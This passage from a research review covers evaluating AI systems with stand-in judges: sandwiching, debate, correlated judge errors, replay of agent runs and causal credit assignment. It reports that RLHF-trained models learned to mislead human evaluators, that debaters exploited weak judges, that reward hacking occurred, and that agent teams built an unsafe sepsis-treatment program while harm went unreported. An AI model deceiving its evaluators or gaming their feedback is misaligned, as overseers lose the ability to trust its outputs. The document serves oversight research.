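| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's answers were barely more correct after training in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. In one case, evaluators found the fault in the untrained model's program by reading it, although it passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's program passed 32.6%, but its control flow was hard to follow, and it passed all three tests that the evaluators wrote.

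A researcher who had measured these evaluators on the untrained model's programs would therefore have expected far too few false approvals. Checking whether the evaluators agreed would not have exposed the problem either, because on the programming task their verdicts correlated more closely with one another (0.63) than with the true verdicts (0.49).

Wen and colleagues also trained the model with the true verdicts as its reward. Its answers were correct more often, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the model had learned from the flawed rewards to exploit people's weaknesses.

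Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, offer another explanation for the question-answering results. They found in the code that neither reward model received the passage. During training, the language model received only a short extract, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Without the full passages but with the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

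Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. The finding that people approved more of the wrong answers therefore stands, but it is less certain that ordinary training on human feedback would produce such answers. If they are right, much of the problem came from the missing passages, and a better judge who also lacked the passages could not have fixed it.

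### Testing the stand-in against experts

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to measure how far people can be trusted to supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. The non-experts are in the same position as a researcher who can't check a system's answers directly, except that the experts can tell them afterwards how often they were wrong.

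Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used answer keys in place of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One task used specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other used questions about short stories from QuALITY, and gave participants five minutes for a story that takes at least 15 to read. Four people answered 100 questions on each task with the model's help, and another 100 without it.

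| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between one person and the experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the story questions. But a person with the model still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, which is a high error rate for an oracle. Even when the four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims because they sounded plausible.

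The experiment was also easier than real supervision, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Sandwiching can only measure a stand-in's error rate on tasks where experts or answer keys exist, so applying the result to harder tasks assumes that the rate stays the same.

### The same debate before different judges

In a debate, two language models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Researchers can keep the debaters fixed and change the judge, so debate is a convenient way to test how much the result depends on the choice of oracle. Most of these experiments measure accuracy.

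In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about QuALITY stories that only the debaters could read. When GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters, language-model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. If the two groups' questions were equally hard, replacing the model judge with a person halved the failures in the debates. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo when all three judged the same debates, however strong the debaters were.

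Khan and colleagues then read the debates that people had judged wrongly. The most common cause was a weak argument by the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from the debaters. A researcher who used the model judge as the oracle, instead of people, would have blamed the debaters for roughly twice as many failures.

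In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) kept Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and tested four judges. When the judge could not see the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, but Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse judging debates than answering the questions themselves. Showing a stand-in oracle the debaters' arguments can therefore make it less accurate, even when it is strong enough to follow them.

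One-sided arguments are especially risky. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultancy with consultants who argued for the answer they believed. Judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, while in debate they noticed wrong answers much more often. Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it. A person who checks the email assistant's replies should therefore see more than the assistant's own defence of them.

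Later work tries to predict which judges will benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming or logic problems and a second model criticise the solution. The judge did better with the critic than with the solver alone in three of five pairings of models, mainly because it was less likely to accept wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these two conditions predict when a critic will help. Most of the benefit came from a single critique. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did better when the two models worked through their disagreement together,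 while stronger judges did better with a debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

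The benefit of the debates was clearest for people, but they were still right only 57.6% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing gives 50%. They would have made a far worse oracle than GPT-5.2, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. How much a judge gains from a debate is a poor guide to how accurate it is afterwards.

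Researchers have also begun to use debate for training, where a judge's mistakes can shape the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit a weak judge.

### Stronger models with the same blind spots

Suppose the email assistant has two drafts for each of 1,000 messages, and only one of each pair is acceptable. The reward model and the stronger model that replaces it as judge each pick the right draft 90% of the time. The table shows how much harm shared weaknesses can do by comparing the results when the two models' errors are independent with the results when 60 of each model's 100 errors are on the same messages.

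| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the bad draft | 10 messages | 60 messages |
| Reward model's 100 failures that the stand-in repairs | 90 | 40 |
| Reward model's accuracy, according to the stand-in | 82% | 92% |

The reward model is equally faulty in both columns. When the two models share errors, the reward model looks better than it is, and the researcher blames the generator for 60 of the reward model's failures. The researcher can't detect this from the stand-in's overall accuracy of 90%, and needs to know how accurate the stand-in is on the messages that the reward model got wrong.

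Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

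Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it gave them no credit for questions it got wrong itself. A stand-in weaker than the generator may therefore reject good drafts and make the generator look worse than it is.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so any measure of resemblance has to allow for that:

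κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the email example, two independent judges with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of messages. With 60 shared errors they agree on 92%, which gives a κ of 0.56. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The researchers also found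 that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a more capable oracle may also be less independent.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges recognise and favour their own writing, and that later research traced this preference partly to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters who supplied the reference scores sometimes disagreed.

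### Do judges match experts?

Many recent evaluations check a language-model judge against experts, usually with κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), one of the three grading criteria was whether a proposed law was valid. On that criterion, the judge's κ with the experts' combined verdict was 0.82, and κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 13 studies, reports agreement between judges and experts ranging from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

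Such figures depend on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, points out that averaging experts' scores removes some of their individual quirks. A judge can therefore agree with the average more closely than two experts agree with each other, even if it judges no better than they do.

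A judge's agreement with experts also means little when the experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, and random choices would agree 50% of the time. The test covered ten pairs.

In oracle substitution, the stand-in has to judge text written by models, so comparisons on such text are the most relevant. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether a language-model judge could replace a human grader. The judge passed the test on 30 solutions written by people but failed it on 15 written by language models, where its agreement (κ) on whether a solution deserved a pass fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The samples are small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a judge that has been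 tested only on human writing.

### Allowing for an imperfect oracle

A researcher who knows how often the stand-in errs can correct the result. Let t be the chance that it finds an acceptable draft when there is one, and f the chance that it approves a bad draft when there is none. If the true share of failures with an acceptable draft is J, and the stand-in's own approval decides what counts as repaired, the experiment will report a recovery of

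R = tJ + f(1 − J),

which gives J = (R − f) / (t − f).

In the example that opened the section, the person reported 90 repairs in 200 failures, with t at 70% and f at 20%. The formula gives (0.45 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 50%, or 100 failures, which is correct. However, dividing by 0.5 doubles the sampling error, from 3.5 to 7 percentage points. The correction also can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong, and a stand-in whose t and f are nearly equal is useless.

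To estimate t and f, the researcher needs items with known answers. As with any verifier, these should come from the same generator as the failures under study. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend measuring each pairing of judge and model separately.

Where known answers are scarce, the stand-in can abstain when it is unsure. The researcher should leave those cases undecided instead of attributing them to the generator. In Khan and colleagues' debates, discarding human verdicts with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. On Carro and colleagues' harder questions, a similar cut-off raised people's accuracy only from 61% to 74%.

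Several oracles are better than one if their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same figure: n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

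independent ones. At a correlation of 0.21, no number of judges would be worth more than 4.8. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where the evidence did not support it. Hossain and colleagues advise using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared errors and to choose a voting method.

Discussion among judges can also affect their accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave their model judges true or false beliefs about a topic and had them discuss each debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of copies of one model. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. It is therefore safer to record each judge's verdict before any discussion.

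Comparing two oracles can also help estimate how many failures both have missed. Suppose each repairs 70 of the reward model's failures, and 49 of these are the same. If their errors are independent, a perfect judge would repair about 70 × 70 / 49 = 100 failures. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Shared errors make the estimate too low. If 60 of the repairs were the same, for example, it would drop to 82, so the method gives a lower bound when the oracles share errors.

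On tasks with known answers, the researcher can start with a perfect oracle and make it worse by known amounts, as Chen, White and colleagues did with their artificial judge for tree search. In best-of-n sampling, an oracle that picks a bad draft in 10%, 20% or 30% of cases should repair 90%, 80% or 70% of the judge's failures. When a search uses the judge repeatedly, the share repaired can fall much faster. If ten decisions in a row must all be right, an oracle that errs on 10% of them repairs only 35% of the failures, so the test misses most of the failures the judge caused.

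Random errors are a mild test, however. In the example with 1,000 messages, a stand-in with 90% accuracy could correct all of the reward model's 100 failures or none of them, depending on how many errors the two share. A second series of tests that concentrates the added errors on the original judge's failures would show how much overlap is needed to change the verdict.

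## How are failures located in reasoning and action that take many steps?

Each step in a long chain of reasoning or action builds on the ones before it, so an early error can change everything that follows, whereas a bad draft in best-of-n sampling has no effect on the other drafts.

Suppose the email assistant becomes a refund agent that looks up a customer's order, works out what the customer is owed, issues the payment and writes a reply. It opens an older order by mistake, sees that the refund for that order went out last month, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The reply is false, but it matches the record the agent opened. A perfect judge would approve the reply if it saw only the reply and that record.

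An error can appear at a later step than the one that caused it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this problem in checkers that go through a chain of reasoning in order. A wrong step can look plausible until its consequences appear, so the first step the checker rejects may only expose an earlier error.

Swapping a component is also harder in an agent. The same language model often plans, acts and checks its own work, so replacing it changes all three. And because the model's choices are partly random, a failed run may succeed on a second attempt even without a repair.

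### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay deals with these problems by changing a single step. The researcher restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, replaces one message or action with a corrected version, and lets the original system continue. Because the rest of the run can vary, the researcher repeats this several times and compares the results with uncorrected runs from the same point.

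The uncorrected runs can either keep the original step or let the agent redo it. The table gives invented results for the refund agent.

| At the step where the agent opened the wrong order | Correct replies in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| The original choice stays | 1 |
| The agent chooses again | 4 |
| The researcher opens the right order | 15 |

The rise from 1 to 15 shows how much that choice mattered. When the agent chose again, it usually failed again, so the original failure was probably not a rare accident. If 14 of those runs had succeeded, retrying would have fixed most of the problem. The five failures after the correction must have causes later in the run. With so few runs, only large differences are clear. Reliably distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 50% one takes about 40 runs of each kind.

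A log of messages is usually not enough to restore a run, because the agent may also have changed files, opened web pages or updated a database. Restoring a saved state can't reverse a real payment, and live websites change, so replay works best in a simulated environment.

### Finding an error and correcting it

Early work on reasoning used an oracle to replace the part of the process that finds the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks. On the four tasks that people labelled, annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first error was. GPT-4, the best of five models, located it correctly in only 52.9% of chains.

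The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the error was. They kept the steps before the error, had the model write a different version of the faulty step, and let it finish. As a control, they did the same at a random step. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Task | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
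| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but the random control achieved 29% to 59% of the same gain. Without that control, the researchers would have credited the oracle with improvements that came from trying again. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, so finding the error was not the only difficulty.

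Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined a less obvious oracle: the use of an answer key to decide when a model should stop revising its answer. Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-review had used this stopping rule, which prevented models from changing answers that were already correct. With the rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, its score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review and was 41.8% after two.

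Guessing could explain most of the gain from using the oracle. The questions have five options, so a model that gets two more tries and never repeats a rejected option will fix half of its errors by chance. That alone would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9%.

Both studies tested models that are now out of date. Current reasoning models often correct themselves while reasoning, which makes their remaining errors harder to locate from outside. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a strong language model used to find errors in such reasoning often attributed them to lines of argument that the reasoning model had already abandoned. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests self-correction with a replay that adds an error instead of removing one. It inserts faulty reasoning into a model's thinking and lets the model continue.

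Finding the error in a finished record remains difficult. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to do this in mathematics even when they could see a correct solution. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents, which averaged 73 messages each. After reading the whole log once, GPT-5.5 chose exactly the same step as a human annotator in 38.3% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 32.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28.8%. The paper's own method, also called SearchAuditor, has the same model read the log under three different sets of instructions and then settle the disagreements. This raised GPT-5.5's score to 44.9%.

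*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tells a model that its answer is wrong, then compares the step the model names as the error with the one a stronger model chooses. Telling the model that its answer is wrong makes the error easier to find, but it also supplies part of the oracle that Huang and colleagues warned about.

Scores for locating errors also need a simple baseline for comparison. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first step. A program that always guessed the first step would therefore locate 68.1% of these errors without reading the records.

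### Software agents with perfect information

An oracle can also supply information that an agent would otherwise have to find for itself. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) supplied five kinds of information that help an agent fix a software bug. They took perfect versions from the known fix and the benchmark's tests, added them to the agent's instructions and told it to trust them. The agent still had to write the fix. These experiments measured the agent's ability to fix bugs rather than misbehaviour.

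Every kind of information helped. Reproduction tests, which fail because of the bug, helped most on all the benchmarks, and regression tests, which check that the fix breaks nothing else, helped least. The order of the other three varied.

Perfect information is rarely available in practice, so the researchers also had a stronger model find each kind of information and pass it to a weaker agent. The last column shows the range of gains over the weaker agent working alone, on four sets of 100 tasks.

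| Information | What it contains | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | Tests that fail until the bug is fixed | 19 to 28 |
| Execution context | The function calls that lead to the faulty code | 9 to 14 |
| API usage | The functions that the fix should call | 8 to 14 |
| Edit location | The code that needs to change | 6 to 12 |
| Regression test | Tests that already pass and must keep passing | 2 to 4 |

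The benefit of one kind of perfect information can depend on which other kinds the agent already has. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a difficult set of bugs, an agent using GPT-5 fixed 31.7% when given only the execution context. Adding the edit location raised this to 34.1%, probably because both indicate where to look. Adding reproduction tests instead raised it to 79.1%.

The edit location also helped more alongside a reproduction test. The agent fixed 29.1% of the bugs with the location and regression tests, 56.8% with regression and reproduction tests, and 80.0% with the location and reproduction tests. Knowing where to make a change seems to help much more when the agent can also see what is going wrong, which fits the earlier finding in *Beyond Localization* that agents with the true location still failed to fix most bugs. With all five kinds of information, the agent fixed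 at least 97% of the bugs on every benchmark.

The perfect reproduction tests come from the benchmark's own grading, so they reveal part of what a correct fix must do. Li and colleagues read 50 of the agent's fixes and found none that cheated the tests. The gains from tests that the stronger model wrote are better evidence, because that model had no access to the official tests.

One of their comparisons is less secure. On SWE-bench Live, GPT-5 fixed 64.0% of bugs when the execution context came from a real error message and 39.9% when the researchers had to reconstruct it. They conclude that real error messages are more useful, but bugs that produce an error message may be easier to fix than bugs that silently give a wrong result. Supplying both kinds of context for the same bugs would separate the two explanations.

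### Blame from logs and blame from replay

Most attempts to explain an agent's failure rely on reading its log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied systems in which several language-model agents work together. They call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest if there are several. Three experts labelled these errors by reading the logs of 184 failures, though replaying each run with the error corrected could test the labels directly. The definition assumes that the agents act correctly after the corrected step, whereas in a replay the original system may go wrong again.

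The experts spent about 84 hours on the task and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated results matched the experts' choice of agent in 53.5% of cases and their choice of step in 14.2%.

Some of this poor performance may be due to uncertainty in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans one after another, and each plan had its own errors. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

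DoVer uses an experiment to locate failures, rather than an argument about labels. It splits a failed run into attempts, each beginning where the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses what went wrong and rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. DoVer then restores the run to that point and continues it three times with the edit.

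If at least two of the three runs succeed, DoVer counts the guess as validated. If the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no further progress, it counts the guess as refuted. On 63 attempts at the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, DoVer validated 35% of the guesses, partly validated 13% and refuted 24%. The other 29% were inconclusive, often because the agents had not followed the edited instruction. On 99 attempts from a harder mix of questions, it validated 16%, and 58% were inconclusive.

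In some inconclusive cases, the web-browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files, so better instructions made no difference. After the researchers fixed these two problems, DoVer's edits solved three of the inconclusive cases.

DoVer's main results don't include unedited reruns, so it is unclear how many of the guesses were validated by chance. Suppose an edit does nothing, but the task succeeds in 20% of reruns. At least two of three runs will then succeed 10% of the time. If the task succeeds in 40% of reruns, this rises to 35%.

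Liang and colleagues included the missing comparison. They took failed runs by two search agents, Kimi-K2.6 and Quest-35B, and had GPT-5.5 diagnose each one. They then resumed each run from the step GPT-5.5 identified as the cause of the failure, with a message on how to proceed. The table shows the share of failed runs that ended with the right answer.

| Treatment | Kimi-K2.6 (213 failures) | Quest-35B (300 failures) |
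|---|---|---|
| Fresh start without advice | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| General advice to reconsider, at the step SearchAuditor blamed | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Specific advice after one reading of the log | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Specific advice from SearchAuditor | 17.4% | 10.3% |

A fresh start worked better than resuming the run with advice from a single reading of the log. Liang and colleagues suggest that a resumed agent keeps relying on its earlier faulty reasoning. SearchAuditor's advice did much better than general advice given at the same step, so the content of the advice mattered, not just where it was given. But GPT-5.5 may have supplied knowledge that the search agent lacked, in which case the recovery doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right.

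The annotators attributed only 22.8% of the failures in the logs to evidence the agent never looked for. In 25% of failures, the right answer appeared word for word in pages the agent had retrieved, so the agent had failed to recognise or use it. Agents that searched more had fewer failures from evidence they never looked for, but more from mishandling possible answers or ignoring part of the question. More search therefore left judgment, in the sense used for best-of-n sampling, as the main obstacle.

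Agents can also diagnose their own team's failure. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent reviewed its own part in a failed run and then voted privately on what had gone wrong. This beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on the same culprit, often the wrong one.

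### Why teams of agents can act less safely

These studies of agents all concern failures to complete a task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied ethical behaviour. On 12 consulting and software tasks, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical standards less well.

*Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), investigated why. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers,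 all running on the same model.

The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five Claude models tested), 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor guide to its gap on another.

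Since the same model did better alone, lack of skill can't easily explain the team's results. But a dangerous program doesn't show that the agents chose to put cost before patients. They may not have known how badly it performed, because each programmer worked on one part and often nobody tested the whole program. On average, an agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task. With Mythos Preview, teams were also less likely than a single agent to try to fix the harm once they had noticed it.

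The table shows how much each change to the team raised the safety score, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

| Change to the team | Sepsis, in points | News, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One programmer responsible for safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
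| Written safety requirements from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The most reliable change was combining written requirements with a safety lead who had authority to edit any part of the program. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system. The researchers also tested a single agent with extra safety instructions, to check that the successful changes did more than remind agents to care about safety.

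On consulting proposals, the gap was clear only with the older Claude Opus 4.1. An ethics lead with authority over the team raised the team's ethical score above the single agent's.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Allowing for these three behaviours removed 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. This is weaker evidence than the effects of the changes themselves, because they assigned runs at random to different kinds of team but only observed whether agents tested the program. Something else may have influenced both the testing and the safety score.

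None of these comparisons replaces one component with an oracle. The safety lead comes closest, because one programmer gets different instructions while the underlying model stays the same. But the lead also gains new powers over everyone else's work, which changes the team's structure. The group chat changes how agents communicate, the written requirements change what all of them read, and using a single agent removes the team. Comparing teams that run on different models replaces every agent at once.

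A true component swap would replace only the manager, or only one programmer, with a person or a stronger model. The researchers' software would allow this because each agent can use a different model. Replay could also test their explanation directly. A researcher could restore a run to the moment when a programmer notices missed sepsis cases and says nothing, insert a message reporting them to the manager, and see how often the team then fixes the program.

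## When does a substitution blame the wrong component?

Even a perfect oracle can lead a researcher to blame the wrong component, because the effect of repairing one component depends on the condition of the others, and the replacement may bring in information, computing time or a writing style that the original lacked. Human and model stand-ins also make errors, which add to these problems.

### Repairs that depend on each other

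Suppose the email assistant sends acceptable replies to 40 of 100 messages, and a researcher tries every combination of two repairs. The oracle generator is a person who adds one careful draft to each pool. The oracle judge picks an acceptable draft whenever the pool contains one. The table gives the number of acceptable replies for each combination in this invented example.

| | Real judge | Oracle judge |
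|---|---|---|
| Real generator | 40 | 50 |
| Oracle generator | 60 | 95 |

For the last 5 messages the order record is wrong, so even the person's drafts are unacceptable.

The oracle generator alone adds 20 points, the oracle judge alone adds 10, and the two together add 55. Because of the interaction of 55 − 20 − 10 = 25 points, the component that looks like the bigger problem depends on which one the researcher replaces first. A researcher who replaces the generator first attributes 20 points to the generator and the other 35 to the judge. One who replaces the judge first attributes 10 points to the judge and 45 to the generator.

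Sorting the 55 repairable failures shows where the interaction comes from.

| | Real judge picks the person's draft | Real judge passes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Pool already had an acceptable draft | 4 (either repair works) | 6 (only the oracle judge works) |
| Pool had none | 16 (only the oracle generator works) | 29 (both repairs needed) |

The interaction is the number of failures that need both repairs minus the number that either repair alone would fix, or 29 − 4 = 25. The same totals could also come from 35 failures that need both repairs and 10 that either alone would fix. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to store the result for each message, not just the averages.

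### Failures with two sufficient causes

In the 29 failures that need both repairs, each fault alone is enough to spoil the reply. A single substitution therefore shows no change, and a careless reader would conclude that neither component is at fault. The same problem arises in law with the "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in cases about civil wrongs.

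Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate the weakness of the but-for test with two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest. Either match alone would burn the whole forest down. The forest would still have burned without the first match, or without the second, so by the but-for test neither match caused the fire.

Their own definition lets the test change other facts first. Roughly, one event causes another if the second depends on the first under some altered circumstances, and the alteration alone doesn't prevent the second. If the second match is removed, the forest still burns, but now only because of the first. The first match is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. For the 29 messages, the altered circumstance is a repaired judge. The reply still fails after that change, but repairing the generator as well fixes it. Showing this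 takes a run with both oracles, so two separate substitutions are not enough.

A later version of the definition treats the two matches as one joint cause and gives each a responsibility of 1/2, as *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) explains with a similar example. If it had taken both matches to burn down the forest, each would have a responsibility of 1, because removing either would have saved the forest. The 4 failures that either repair would fix are like this second case. Responsibilities can therefore add up to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame.

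Halpern and Pearl also stress that every claim about causes depends on the model chosen to describe the situation. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen can't be a cause in a model that treats it as part of the background. Likewise, an experiment that swaps only the generator and the judge can't identify the order record as a cause, even though the record spoiled 5 of the replies.

### Dividing the credit

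Researchers who want a single figure for each part often use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It averages what a part adds over every possible order of repair. In the example, the generator gets (20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5 points and the judge gets (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5, which add up to 55. For k parts, the Shapley value of part i is

Σ [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

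where S runs over every set of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the gain from repairing those parts. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

*Compositional RL* (2026) lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes any result gets nothing, and when games are combined, their shares combine in the same way. With two parts, these conditions give each part its separate gain plus half of the interaction, so the generator gets 20 + 12.5 and the judge gets 10 + 12.5.

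The even split comes from the conditions, not the experiment. Dividing the 25 points in proportion to the separate gains would fit the four measurements equally well, and would give totals of 36.7 for the generator and 18.3 for the judge. The Shapley value also gives each part half the credit both when a failure needs both repairs and when either repair would fix it. An engineer needs to know which case applies, because the first requires both repairs and the second requires only the easier one.

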